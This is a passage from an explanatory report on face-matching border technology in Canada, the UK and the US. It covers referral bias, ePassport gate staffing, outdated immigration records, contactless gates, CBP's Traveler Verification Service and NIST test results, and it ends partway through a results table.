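The size of the gap also suggests that face matching is not the sole cause. The customs figures for Middle Eastern and EU passports differ by more than ten percentage points. Failed matches could explain all of that difference only if the failure rates differed by at least as much and every extra failure led to a customs inspection. The agency told NSIRA that the kiosks have no code for referring someone because of a failed match, so an officer would have to decide to make any such referral.

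Biometric Update's *Canada border agency investigating possible bias of biometric airport kiosks* reports that, in the study CBC obtained, officers had ordered only 140,000 of roughly 2 million customs inspections at their own discretion. Kiosks prompted most of the rest. But officers also overruled about six in ten of the kiosks' referrals, which is hard to reconcile with Israel's description of the officers' review as cursory.

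Frequent overrides by officers can create a gap between groups of travellers even when the machine refers them at the same rate. Suppose the kiosks refer 10 in every 100 travellers from each of two countries, and officers then let through eight of the ten from one country and four of the ten from the other. Two in every 100 travellers from the first country go to secondary inspection, compared with six in every 100 from the second.

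Purely manual referrals reportedly showed no similar gap, which would suggest that the machines were the source, but this evidence is uncertain. In its summary of the same study, 610 CKTB attributes the higher referral rates to border officers. A later internal review, CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, compared customs referrals with the mix of arriving passengers, grouping countries by income. (GBA+ is the Canadian government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups.) Officers' choices departed further from the passenger mix than those of the agency's targeting centre. That comparison did not involve the kiosks, but it makes it hard to treat human referrals as a neutral baseline.

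None of this rules out a problem with the face matching. A failed match still brings extra scrutiny from the officer who reads the receipt, and the agency does not track how often that leads to secondary inspection. Worried agency staff discussed the problem by email. One wrote that they had first thought "maybe it was just the press making a fuss" about errors on darker skin, but had since accepted that research had found a real problem across the industry.

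### What the agency withheld, and what later reviews found

CBC also obtained a heavily redacted agency report titled "Facial Matching at Primary Inspection Kiosks". The agency withheld the kiosks' overall error rates and how those rates differ between ethnic groups. In IT World Canada's *Canada should stop using facial recognition at border crossings, says legal clinic*, Israel objected that publishing these rates would not undermine the kiosks.

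The agency has a reasonable case for keeping some error rates secret, because a table of false match rates by group and airport could help an impostor choose where to try a borrowed passport. It could publish only the false rejection rates, which are much less useful to an impostor and matter most to genuine travellers.

NSIRA's study later reported results from the agency's 2020 tests of the four algorithms in its three kiosk designs. At airports that used one of these algorithms, women, younger people and older people had lower match rates, with gaps of 2% to 4%. If these are percentage points, the kiosks would fail to match 20,000 to 40,000 more women than men per million of each. The gaps, which NSIRA calls small, are larger than the entire 1.08% false rejection rate of the mid-ranked algorithm in NIST's 2026 border test. The conditions differ, so this is only weak evidence that newer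 software or better cameras could remove most of the gap.

The published results cover sex and age, and the agency described its work on ethnicity as "nascent". Airports buy their own kiosks and software, so accuracy also varies between airports, and a traveller who fails to match at one may match at another.

The agency's later evaluation of its treatment of travellers was also inconclusive, as the agency found that its data could neither prove nor disprove discrimination. The public version blanks out the referral rates for every continent but includes a survey in which 227 of 922 frontline staff, about a quarter, said they had seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the past two years. Most of these witnesses thought race or national origin was at least part of the reason, and 41% had not reported what they saw.

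Canada has since added more automated selection. CP24's *CBSA to expand use of AI screening tool at land borders* (2025) describes a tool that flags higher-risk travellers for secondary examination, though officers make the final decision. Bagheri, a specialist in responsible AI, warned that such tools can learn biases from historical data and that officers may favour the tool's suggestion over their own knowledge. If past referrals were uneven, a tool trained on them could repeat the pattern even without analysing faces.

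### Remedies and the evidence for them

Replacing the software is the remedy with the best evidence. Canada's passport office tested a new algorithm in 2021 and found smaller differences by age and sex, and better matching of photographs taken 15 years apart. The test did not cover race or ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether those differences also shrank.

Changing the threshold is cheaper, and the border agency's 2020 tests found that it could improve matching at some airports. The agency also considered a separate threshold for women, which would wrongly reject fewer women, but recognised that this could increase false matches. The passport office already keeps separate galleries by age group and gender so that it can adjust the threshold for each. At a border, different thresholds would make it easier for some impostors to pass than others, which an agency may find hard to defend.

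A new photograph helps only if it is a good one. When Canada moved its trusted-traveller programme, NEXUS, from iris scans to face matching in 2019, the agency used members' passport photographs because they gave better matches than the membership photographs. Officers had taken the membership photographs at varying distances and in varying light. An officer who photographs a rejected traveller at a busy desk could therefore replace the existing picture with a worse one. Grother's ageing results also suggest that most adults would gain little by renewing a passport a year or two early. Teenagers and people whose faces have changed suddenly should benefit most.

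NIST's evidence on lighting and camera height is about what causes the errors. Correcting those causes should help, but the evidence does not show how many rejections a new lamp would prevent. An airport could find out by changing the lamps at half its gates and comparing the results for travellers of varied skin tones at different times of day.

Wheelchair users face a separate problem, which wider gates only partly solve. They can enter a wide lane and still fail the check because the camera points over their heads. The lane width, passport reader height and camera range all have to suit the same person.

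A staffed lane is the only remedy that works for every cause of rejection, including undiagnosed ones. At Canadian airports with kiosks, 93.2% of travellers used them in 2019–20, and the agency wanted to raise this to 95%. It accepted that some people would need an officer because of their age, language, documents or dislike of the technology. The agency can pursue the higher target and still serve the remaining 5% well only if it also measures how long they wait. Promising equal speed would require published waiting times for kiosks and staffed lanes at the same hour.

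To use the staffed route, travellers also have to know it exists. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, surveyed hundreds of American air travellers, and 99% said security officers had not told them aloud that they could decline the face scan, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*.

Moving travellers to a staffed lane will not make their treatment equal if the officers are the ones treating them differently. CBSA's evaluation suggests using random examinations to test the beliefs behind referrals. Suppose officers refer travellers from one country five times as often as those from another, but random checks find the same rate of offences in both groups. The officers would then have no basis for referring the first group more often. The agency could test its kiosks in a similar way by recording every failed match, the officer's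 explanation for it and what happened to the traveller next.

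## Passport gates in the United Kingdom

Britain is a good place to test whether a staffed desk protects travellers, because independent inspectors have examined both its passport gates and the officers who work around them. Border Force has used gates since 2008 and had 293 in operation in June 2026, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026). Neal (2022) reported in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that about 70% to 80% of eligible passengers used them before the pandemic. Neal was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who scrutinises the Home Office's border work. The Home Office is Britain's interior ministry.

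### How a gate grants permission to enter

British and Irish citizens need no permission to enter the country, so a gate only has to confirm who they are. Most other visitors need legal permission, called "leave to enter", which immigration officers used to give in person. Under a 2010 order, an officer could authorise some categories of traveller in advance to enter through a gate. The Home Office's *Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2019* removed the need for this authorisation for visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. These visitors obtain leave by passing through the gate. It lasts six months and does not allow them to work or claim public funds. EU visitors have entered on the same basis since the end of 2020, when free movement between Britain and the EU ended.

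Visitors who enter this way get no notice of their leave to enter and no stamp. The gate also cannot check why they have come, so it cannot distinguish a tourist from a performer on a short contract who needs an officer's stamp. According to the government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*, a performer who uses a gate by mistake should find an officer before leaving the airport.

Caroline Nokes, then immigration minister, told MPs that one officer had to monitor each bank of five gates "to authorise admission" (Hansard, *Draft Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2018*, 2019). Yet the order's explanatory note describes entry "with no authorisation by an immigration officer". The officer can step in, but a visitor's leave to enter does not depend on the officer doing anything.

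A visitor whom the gate rejects has no leave to enter until an officer grants it. In *B5JSSK* (2019), its internal guidance on the seven nationalities, the Home Office told officers who handle referrals to complete the full set of checks on each person, and reminded them that visitors who used a gate "would not have been questioned at all". Two American tourists with the same plans can therefore arrive on the same flight, and one can enter without being questioned while the other, whose face did not match, has to satisfy an officer.

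This difference may affect who gets in. According to Neal, the Home Office recorded a fall in refusals of entry among the seven nationalities after the gates opened to them, but had not established the cause. Officers may have been refusing some visitors whom the gates now let through. If so, a false rejection slightly raises a visitor's risk of refusal, because it leads to questions from an officer that people who pass through the gate don't face. That would fall short of Frontex's principle of equal outcomes at gates and desks.

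Nokes argued that the change would also help people who could not use the gates. The government expected up to 6.5 million passengers to leave the staffed queue for non-European travellers, which would shorten it for those who remained. The number of people using the gates had already grown from 1 million in 2009 to nearly 52 million in the year to June 2018.

Nokes also told MPs that this was not a cost-cutting measure and that the number of officers was rising. But in 2016, when Border Force asked for money for more gates, it expected air passenger numbers to grow by 5% a year and its own workforce to shrink by 11% by 2020. Together those changes would have meant about 37% more passengers per officer. Officers who spoke to Neal's inspectors did not want to go back to working without gates, and one called them "our saviour".

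### How many travellers the gates reject

The Home Office aims to keep referrals below 8% of the people who use the gates. With 52 million users a year, that would allow up to 4.2 million referrals, or about 11,400 a day. The actual rate may be well below 8%. Germany's gates would have met the target in 2018.

False rejections probably account for a small part of the referrals. The Home Office gave Neal's inspectors no error rates for the software then in use, but it showed them a projection for a planned replacement, with a false rejection rate below 0.1%. On the same traffic, that would be fewer than 52,000 people a year. If referrals were near the 8% ceiling, about 99% of the travellers at the desk would be there for some other reason. The projection could be optimistic, because it described a supplier's product that the Home Office had not yet installed at the border. The projected false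 acceptance rate is unclear, because the inspection report gives it both as about 0.01% and as 1 in 100,000, which is ten times lower.

The Home Office said it had not altered the gates' face-matching algorithm since 2013, and the threshold had not changed either. The algorithm that failed to match Grother's photographs of John Lennon dated from 2014. Until at least early 2021, British travellers with nine-year-old passport photographs were relying on software from about the same period.

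A senior manager told the inspectors that the Home Office knew of research suggesting that such algorithms reject more people of colour. The issue had become "more noticeable" as more nationalities used the gates, because developers had built the older algorithms using mostly European faces. The 2019 order therefore gave visitors from Japan, Singapore and South Korea a faster way in that depended on software that may have worked less well for them. The Home Office expected the replacement software to improve this.

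Complaints could have shown whether the same people were failing repeatedly. The inspectors asked for complaints about the gates, but the Home Office could not extract them from its records.

Wheelchair users could enter few gates. Before the 2019 expansion, Heathrow Terminal 2, Gatwick's North Terminal and the Eurostar terminal in Brussels had one wider gate each, and the Home Office considered installing others only when a port asked. Everyone else who could not use a gate because of a disability went to the airport's medical assistance desk. Border Force staff said the queue there was often shorter than the one for the gates, so being unable to use a gate may sometimes have saved time.

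### The officers around the gates

The inspectors went back in May 2023 to watch the gates at Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted. In *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, Neal (2024) compared the work of three kinds of officer with Home Office guidance.

| Officer | Main job | Guidance | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roving officer | Watches the queue for children at risk, other vulnerable people and security concerns | At least two where there are more than ten gates | One at each airport, even with 30 gates open at Stansted |
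| Monitoring officer | Supervises the gates on screens | 30 minutes at a time, and no more than an hour | 105 minutes at Stansted and almost two hours at Luton |
| Referrals officer | Deals face to face with people whom the gates reject | Full checks, and active consideration of face-checking equipment | In post at all three airports, but never seen using the equipment |

The referrals officer matters most to a rejected traveller, and this was the best-staffed of the three jobs, with up to six officers at busy times. Most were alert and could explain how they looked for impostors and protected children travelling alone. At Heathrow their desks had a clear view of the gates and were next to the monitoring officer, so the two could discuss a case directly. The report also mentions Heathrow referrals desks that were empty for a significant period. This seems to conflict with its statement that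 a referrals officer was always in post, unless other desks stayed open.

At Luton, referrals officers also had to deal with aircrew, airport staff and passengers who needed special assistance. Travellers whom the gates had wrongly rejected competed for the officers' attention with these people, who had not tried to use the gates. The hall was crowded and noisy, and some of the conversations were tense.

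A shortage of radios made this worse. One Heathrow referrals officer had neither a radio nor a desk telephone when a passenger triggered an alert, and had to leave the desk to process it. A colleague used a mobile phone to call a manager, who arrived eight minutes later and asked, "Did somebody call?" At Stansted, referrals officers with a question left their desks to knock on the managers' room window, and sometimes handed passports over the top of it. Three monitoring officers there shared one radio. The report contradicts itself about Luton, stating in one place that referrals officers had no radios and in another that they had them, with clear benefits.

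Neal treated these failures mainly as risks to border security and staff safety. They also delay travellers, because a referrals queue stops whenever its officer leaves the desk.

The unused equipment, which most desks had, was a camera with face recognition software that helps an officer decide whether a passport belongs to the person carrying it. It could give a falsely rejected traveller a second chance in different light and at a different angle, although it might repeat the gate's mistake if its software had the same weaknesses. Without it, officers rely on their own eyes and on questioning, and people also make mistakes comparing faces. The inspectors suspected that officers rarely used the equipment because most referrals had nothing to do with the face. This is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that the visits provide no evidence about how well officers correct a failed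 match.

The earlier inspection had heard that monitoring officers worked stints of two or three hours, and the Home Office had accepted a recommendation to limit these to one hour. It reissued the instructions and considered the matter closed. But officers at Stansted told the inspectors that their rostered stints averaged 90 minutes, and Luton's relief officers often had to go to other duties instead of taking over. A tired monitoring officer is more of a danger to border security than to a falsely rejected traveller, because that traveller will see another officer anyway, while nobody else supervises the entry of people whom the gate accepts.

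Some of the supervision worked well. When a fault at Stansted left one gate's exit doors stuck open, a monitoring officer noticed at once, stopped the passenger and confirmed with a colleague that the system had admitted the last person correctly. A roving officer spotted a passport with missing pages and sent its holder to a forgery specialist. The gate might have missed this, because it reads only the photo page and the chip.

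Roving officers also spent much of their time directing the queue and showing people how to use the gates. Inspectors said this distracted the officers from protecting vulnerable passengers, and airports are supposed to provide staff called presenters to do it. The help is useful to travellers, because someone told to take off their glasses before entering the gate may avoid being sent to the referrals desk. Airports that cut the number of presenters can therefore expect more referrals and more distracted officers.

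The visits covered only three airports on three days, so they are limited evidence about the country as a whole. But Border Force knew the inspectors were coming, and had asked them to postpone the Stansted visit by a week because of evacuation flights from Sudan. If staffing fell short of the guidance during announced visits, it was probably no better on other days.

### Old records and missing permissions

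The most common complaint from managers at Luton and Stansted was about outdated Home Office data. After Britain left the EU, EU citizens living there had to apply for a new immigration status called settled status. Some were refused at first but succeeded when they reapplied. If the old refusal stayed on Home Office systems, the gate rejected them even though they were entitled to use it.

There were enough of these rejections to determine how the airports used their staff. Luton often had up to four referrals officers on duty, and Stansted had six during the inspectors' visit. Officers had to question each of these passengers, and often detained them briefly while making enquiries. Managers at Stansted said that their casework had risen by 400% since Britain left the EU, and that most cases began at the gates. At Luton, people whose passports had merely failed to scan waited in the same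 queue, and staff said many of them were unhappy.

This is the kind of repeated lockout that Israel warned about, but it involves no face recognition error. Neither a better camera nor a new photograph would help someone whose record is wrong. The officer can admit the person each time, but the next gate will reject them again until someone corrects the record. Neal concluded that deleting old entries on time would have led to far fewer referrals at both airports and left officers more time to look for impostors.

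A rough calculation shows how much old records could matter. Suppose each of Stansted's 30 gates handles a passenger every 20 seconds, or 5,400 an hour in total. A referral rate of 8% would send 432 of them to the desk each hour, where six officers would have 50 seconds for each person. If half of the referrals came from old records, deleting those records would double the time for each remaining person. The processing time and the share of referrals from old records are invented, but at any airport, more referrals leave the same number of officers with less time for each person.

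A missing digital permission can now also keep the gate shut. Since February 2026 Britain has enforced a rule that visitors who do not need a visa must obtain an Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) online before the trip. Everyone travelling to Britain now needs a British or Irish passport, an ETA or an eVisa (a digital record of immigration status), according to the Home Office's *Border and immigration systems*. In 2026 the government added lack of digital permission to the reasons for rejection in *Getting through the UK border faster* (2016), its public advice for travellers.

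Checking permission at the gate makes sense, because passing through the gate gives visitors leave to enter, and without the check it would admit people who had not met the requirement. As a result, a traveller with an undamaged passport and a perfect face match can still be sent to the desk. Some of these travellers lack permission, but others may have it and be rejected because their database entry is old or incomplete, as happened with settled status. Enforcement before travel should stop many people without permission from boarding, so data errors could make up a larger share of the remaining cases.

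*Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* warns that Border Force may withhold the details, so the traveller may not find out why the gate rejected them. Secrecy is justified for a person on a watchlist, who could use the explanation to avoid detection next time. But it does not help security to hide from an EU resident that an old application is still on file, and doing so can lead to the same person being sent to the desk again on later trips.

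The referrals officer does see a reason for each rejection. Neal's inspectors watched the Home Office's newer border system, Border Crossing, display it as a code. Before the three airports switched to Border Crossing in 2021, managers also received totals for each cause, including failed face checks, unreadable documents, ineligible nationalities, children below the age limit and incorrect use of the gate. Afterwards they received a weekly report with little more than the numbers of passengers and referrals.

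Managers had used the old figures to find faulty gates and to discuss with airports how many presenters they needed. Without totals by cause, they could no longer tell whether a rise in referrals came from a dirty camera, an unfamiliar type of passport or bad immigration records. Neal recommended restoring this information, which should not be very difficult because the system already produces the codes and only has to store and count them. To detect travellers who are rejected repeatedly, it would also have to link each person's rejections across trips.

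### When all the gates close

During the debate on the 2019 order, the MP Stephen Doughty asked what the back-up plan was if the gates failed. According to Hansard, Nokes spoke about capacity and the greater reliability of the newer gates but did not describe a back-up plan. Neal's inspectors later asked the Home Office for its plans for a complete failure. The department thought it "highly unlikely" that every gate in the country would stop, because it had installed them in separate banks of five. If they all did stop, regions and ports would use their own business continuity plans.

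On the evening of 7 May 2024, gates failed at airports across the country. The Home Office blamed a fault in the wider network, and the gates were working again shortly after midnight. Until then officers had to check arriving passengers by hand, and long queues formed at several of the largest airports. Separate banks of gates protect against a jammed door or a broken camera, but not against the failure of a network they all depend on.

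An outage locks out every traveller at once, including those whom the gates have never rejected. In the Stansted example, 30 gates handled 5,400 people an hour. When the inspectors visited, the airport had six referrals officers, three monitoring officers and one roving officer around its gates. If all ten moved to desks and took 50 seconds per passenger, they would clear 720 people an hour, or 13% of the gates' total. Officers at the ordinary desks could help, but they would also have their own queues.

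Earlier, during the pandemic, Border Force turned off the gates at some airports because officers had to check each passenger's health forms, which the gates could not yet read. Long queues formed even though far fewer people were flying. The forms made each check slower than usual, so the comparison with an ordinary outage is imperfect, but the queues suggest that delays come from a shortage of officers and desks and not only from passenger numbers.

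Shorter failures are more common, but how common is unclear. One officer told inspectors during the first inspection that the gates were down about 30% of the time, while the Home Office's central data put their availability above 99%. The gap could arise because staff remember breakdowns at busy times, while the data averages over every gate and hour. At Stansted in 2023, inspectors saw four outages in two hours, the longest of which stopped a bank of five gates for about 15 minutes. Disruption was small because other gates were still working and the duty manager and the airport's presenters redirected people quickly.

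Border Force also closes gates on purpose. At Glasgow it often closed them for flights it considered high risk for human trafficking, so that an officer would speak to every passenger. Border Force identified 140 potential victims of modern slavery there between April 2018 and December 2020, more than at any other location with gates, although Glasgow had only five gates. Neal attributed this partly to the airport's mix of flights. The figures still suggest that a conversation with an officer can protect some people whom a gate would have let through.

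### Eight-year-olds at the gates

Children have gradually become eligible to use the gates instead of the desks. The original minimum age was 18, and the Home Office lowered it to 12 in 2017 for British and European children travelling with an adult. In 2019 Nokes told MPs there were no plans to admit younger children, partly because their faces change. The limit nevertheless fell to ten and then, on 8 July 2026, to eight. Children must also be at least 120 centimetres tall, according to the government's announcement, *8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026).

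The change makes an estimated 1.5 million more children eligible over a year. It also benefits the adults with them, since travelling with an eight-year-old no longer requires them to join the staffed queue. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026) predicted only a modest easing of queues, mainly in the school holidays, and acknowledged uncertainty about how reliably younger children would use the gates.

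The government advises an adult travelling alone with children to go through the gate first, so a child whom the gate then rejects is separated from the adult. With two adults, one goes first and the other last, so that somebody can stay with the child. These rejections may be relatively frequent, because face recognition is less accurate with children than with adults, as Grother's ageing tests showed. Staff can deal with them easily if they notice quickly and let the parent come back.

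The Home Office judged the risk to child protection small and relied on officers in the arrivals hall to reduce it. Roving officers had the same job in 2023, when inspectors found one at each airport and sometimes none at Stansted. The department promises to review the change every year. A useful review would count how often gates reject eight- and nine-year-olds, and how many roving officers were on duty when children used the gates.

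### Gates without passports

Britain is introducing gates at which eligible travellers do not show a passport. According to *About Face*, an article by the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, the government announced the plan in its 2025 immigration White Paper, after trials at seaports in late 2024. In the White Paper, it promised a pilot at the gates later that year, which the Home Office then held at Manchester Airport. While still reviewing the results, the Home Office planned to extend the technology to more ports from late 2026.

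The wider rollout began in autumn 2026 and is due to finish by early 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *UK airport e-gates to become passport-free and contactless by early 2027*). East Midlands Airport was already using the technology by 20 October, with gates from the travel technology company Amadeus (Burt, 2026, *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*). *UK airports are swapping passports for contactless ‘face scanners’* (Lawrence, 2026) also lists Heathrow, Manchester and Glasgow as planned locations. The government's guide to faster travel now describes contactless entry at participating airports as available to all nationalities that can use the gates, although Lawrence described the gates as a way for British travellers to re-enter the country.

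If travellers don't have to place a passport on the reader, the gate can't reject them because the passport is upside down, still in its cover or has a damaged chip. Travellers who struggle to reach the reader could also benefit, if the lane is wide enough and they are within the camera's view.

With no chip to read, the gate must rely on a photograph that the government already holds, so a person can still fail because that picture is poor or missing, as happened at the Miami cruise terminal. The government has British citizens' photographs from their passport applications. It has other sources for foreign visitors, including the facial image that ETA applicants submit, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport free border trial with biometric e gates*. If the gates use those images, a badly lit picture taken at home could cause a rejection that the photograph on the passport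 chip would have avoided.

A contactless gate also has to work out who the traveller is. At an ordinary gate, the passport supplies a name and the camera checks it. A contactless gate has only the face, so it has to search a gallery of stored faces unless it gets a name from somewhere else. With software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, each search of a gallery of 100,000 people would have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one wrong match. The Home Office could reduce the risk by using passenger lists to keep the gallery small.

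A wrong match would not harm most travellers, because their own photograph would score higher than a stranger's. The danger is greater for people whose photograph is missing or no longer resembles them. An ordinary gate would reject such a person, but a contactless gate could identify them as someone else. The system might then check the other person's permission or watchlist record, and record that person as having entered the country. An officer could correct a rejection on the spot, but probably nobody would correct a misidentification if the gate opened and the traveller walked on.

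Visitors could enter this way without any change to the 2019 order, which requires them to be "travelling on" a passport from an eligible country but not to present it to anyone. A visitor could therefore obtain six months' leave without speaking to an officer, showing a document or receiving any notice. This is convenient, but the visitor may have difficulty if someone later questions their status. Under the 2010 order, a person who claimed to have entered through a gate had to prove when and how they did so. A boarding pass would help, but a wrong name in the gate's records would make this harder to prove.

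The government still tells travellers to keep their passports with them. When a contactless gate does not recognise someone, the traveller could scan the passport so that the gate can compare the face with the photograph on its chip, and go to an officer only if that also fails. This simple check would deal with many failures by giving people with a bad database picture a second chance, and it would shorten the queue for officers. It would not help people whose faces no longer match either photograph or whose immigration record is wrong, but officers would have more time for them.

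## Face matching at United States airports

American airports already search galleries for travellers' faces, as Britain's contactless gates will have to. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people at the border, had checked a billion travellers by face by October 2026, according to *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026). It uses face matching on arrival at every US airport with international arrivals, and on departure at 66.

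Most arriving travellers still see a CBP officer, who photographs and interviews them in a booth, so the booth is not strictly an automated checkpoint. But CBP has automated one decision in the way Israel described, by ordering officers to follow the computer's result. If a traveller aged 14 or over fails the face match, the officer in the booth can no longer let them through.

### From the passenger list to the gallery

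CBP's matching software is called the Traveler Verification Service. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025) describes how it works and is the rule that has governed the system since 26 December 2025. The airline sends CBP its passenger list before the flight. The service then gathers photographs the government already holds of those passengers, from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections. It turns the photographs into templates, which form the gallery for that flight. When a camera photographs a passenger, the service compares the face with those of a few hundred people rather than millions.

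Some passengers are missing from the gallery. The government may have no picture of a first-time visitor from a country whose citizens don't need a visa, or of a soldier travelling on military orders. A mistake in the airline's list can also leave a passenger out. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a typing error and a passenger who recently married and changed their name.

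Unlike a wrong detail in a record, a first-time visitor's problem usually corrects itself, because CBP takes a photograph on arrival that can go into the gallery for the flight home.

### What happens after a failed match

The next step depends on whether the traveller is arriving or leaving.

| Step | Arrival | Boarding a flight out |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery search | CBP officer's camera | Usually a camera that the airline or airport operates |
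| If it finds no match | Comparison with the photograph on the passport chip | Gate agent looks at the passport and boarding pass |
| If doubt remains | Secondary inspection, compulsory from age 14 | Gate agent may call CBP |
| Fingerprints | Reader in every booth | CBP officer's phone app |
| Who can let the traveller go on | Secondary officer, with a supervisor's approval | Gate agent, or a CBP officer who steps in |

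The chip comparison gives arriving travellers a second chance with a different photograph. Some don't get it because their chip is damaged or their document doesn't have one, as is the case for some soldiers. When the comparison fails for a child under 14, the officer in the booth can still choose between an override and a referral. This exception is sensible because children's faces change quickly.

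Fingerprints are a useful fallback because surgery or age can change a face without affecting the fingers. In a 2004 NIST test that the Department cites, the best system was accurate 98.6% of the time with one finger and 99.9% with four or more. But the check works only if the traveller's prints are already on file. CBP normally takes prints on a foreign visitor's first arrival, and the State Department collects them from visa applicants. Children under 14, people over 79 and most Canadian visitors are exempt. A first-time visitor without a visa may therefore have neither a photograph nor fingerprints on file, which leaves the passport chip as the only biometric reference.

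### Why officers lost the override

The Department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) checked how officers dealt with failed matches. Its report, *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), covered all 51.1 million travellers whom CBP processed using facial recognition at airports between May 2019 and September 2021. Officers sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 and over to secondary inspection after a mismatch, as CBP's policy required. That is about one traveller in 2,200, or 26 a day across 238 airports.

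The second comparison probably kept this number low. CBP now estimates that its system correctly matches at least 98% of travellers. If the gallery search had missed 2% of the 51.1 million, about a million people would have needed the chip comparison, 44 times as many as went to secondary inspection for a mismatch. The 98% figure comes from a different period and includes land and sea crossings, so this calculation is only rough.

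CBP tightened the procedure because its officers had missed impostors. Between November 2018 and August 2019, its own testers posed as travellers using other people's documents. The officers mostly followed the rules but did not always identify the testers. In April 2019, CBP told officers to run the chip comparison whenever the gallery search failed, and to refer anyone aged 14 or over who failed both to secondary inspection. Officers there had to complete "thorough inspection procedures" and get a supervisor's approval before releasing the traveller.

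CBP later built these instructions into the software. By the time of the July 2022 audit report, the system no longer let booth officers override a mismatch for anyone aged 14 or over. It made the referral compulsory and alerted a supervisor.

The main benefit of compulsory referral is consistency. An officer cannot excuse one traveller because they seem respectable and refer another with the same result because they seem nervous. In Canada, officers could overrule the kiosks, which alone could have produced differences between nationalities. Compulsory referral removes this source of unequal treatment at the first stage. It does not correct for unequal error rates in the software, because every mismatch now leads to referral.

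In exchange, travellers lost the quickest way to correct a mistake. The officer in the booth can compare the passport with the person and may see at once that a swollen jaw explains the result. That officer could once settle the matter but now has to send the traveller to a colleague. Many of the booth cameras are adjustable, so the officer can still try to prevent a mismatch by taking a better picture before the result appears.

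The number of travellers affected may be small. The auditors found that officers were already making the required referrals, so the new controls mostly enforced an existing practice.

People still make the final decision. The Department states that face matching alone does not determine whether someone may enter. Secondary officers have more time and information than an officer with a queue, so they may decide a falsely rejected traveller's case more carefully. But they already know that the machine found a mismatch, which could influence them through automation bias. The decision also comes later, so the traveller may miss a connecting flight.

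### How many of the rejected travellers were impostors

Over the same 29 months, CBP used face matching to identify 39 impostors at airports. If all of them were among the 23,000 referrals, about one in 590 referred travellers was a known impostor.

Secondary officers may have released some impostors by mistake, and the auditors could not count those. But even if officers caught only one in ten impostors, the 23,000 people referred would have included 390 impostors, and 98% would still have been genuine.

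The first case on the inspector general's list is from 26 September 2020, so all 39 came in roughly the last year of the period. The audit does not break down the referrals by year, but if only a quarter of them fell in that last year, about one in 147 of that year's referrals would have been an impostor, which is still less than 1%.

A mismatch is still a strong warning. CBP found one impostor per 1.3 million arriving travellers, so a person who fails the match is roughly 2,200 times as likely as the average traveller to be an impostor. An officer therefore has good reason to check the person, but not to assume that they are lying.

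Some people counted as impostors have a right to enter the country. CBP admitted at least 12 of the 39 as US citizens. Six of the 39 had criminal records, and prosecutors initially accepted three cases.

CBP's larger published totals don't suit this comparison, because they cover other years and other kinds of crossing. Federal News Network reported more than 1,600 impostors among 223 million travellers since 2018, at airports and elsewhere. Most of the impostors were found at land crossings. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that CBP had identified 46 alleged impostors at airports and 916 at pedestrian crossings. An earlier total of more than 1,000 also came mostly from the Mexican border, according to Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use*. Dividing 1,600 by the airport referrals would wrongly suggest that about 7% of rejected air travellers were impostors,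 roughly 40 times the proportion in the audit.

At airports, CBP made nearly 600 referrals for each impostor it found. That may be reasonable if each referral takes five minutes, but much less so if each takes two hours. The audit tested whether officers followed the procedure, not how long travellers waited.

### Boarding by face

CBP officers do not normally stand at departure gates. An airline or airport camera photographs each passenger and sends the image to the Traveler Verification Service, which searches the gallery for that flight. A match lets CBP record the passenger's departure, and some airlines also accept it instead of a boarding pass.

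If the system finds no match, the gate agent checks the passenger's passport and boarding pass, much as agents did before the cameras. The agent can then let the passenger board without calling CBP. But the system also alerts CBP's departure teams on their phones, and a team may come to the gate, question the passenger and take fingerprints. If the team finds nothing against the passenger, it lets them board.

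Gate agents thus have the discretion that officers in arrival booths have lost. This helps genuine passengers, but Grother and colleagues describe a weakness it creates. Someone who wants to stay in the country illegally could send an accomplice to board in their name, so that the government records them as having left. If the camera rejected the accomplice, the gate agent would probably still let the accomplice board after looking at the documents.

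Grother saw several other problems while visiting airports in June 2019. Some cameras took a picture only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Airline staff sent some passengers straight to the manual check. At one or more gates, the system matched a passenger to someone else on the same flight. This can cause a second failure, because the system may have already recorded that other person as boarded by the time they arrive. A camera also photographed airline staff standing nearby, and the system matched them to passengers.

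When a face match fails at departure, the government's only record that the traveller left is the airline's passenger list. Grother and colleagues warn that this may lead the government to investigate whether a visitor has overstayed, and an overstay can bar someone from returning for years. The 2025 rule gives some protection, because a missing face record does not count against a traveller if the technology or the operation failed. The passenger list should also show that they left.

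It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. When DHS OIG did its audit, the exit programme kept no data on mismatches, so the auditors could examine only arrivals. Subtracting matched passengers from the total on the list would not give the failure rate either, because some passengers board with paper documents without facing the camera.

### NIST's 567 simulated flights

NIST's 2021 study tested how well software could do this matching. Grother and colleagues built 567 galleries, each representing the passengers on one flight with pictures of 420 people whose travel documents came from the same region. The pictures came from airport arrivals. They then searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs of travellers departing in 2018 and early 2019.

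They set the threshold so that about one in 3,333 people who were not on the flight would match someone who was. They then counted the travellers each algorithm failed to match at that setting, and the flights on which it matched every traveller. They ran the test once with one earlier photograph of each traveller and once with all the available photographs, an average of about six each.

| Algorithm | Travellers missed, one photograph | Travellers missed, several photographs | Flights with no misses, one photograph | Flights with no misses, several photographs |
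|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 428 of 567 | 545 of 567 |
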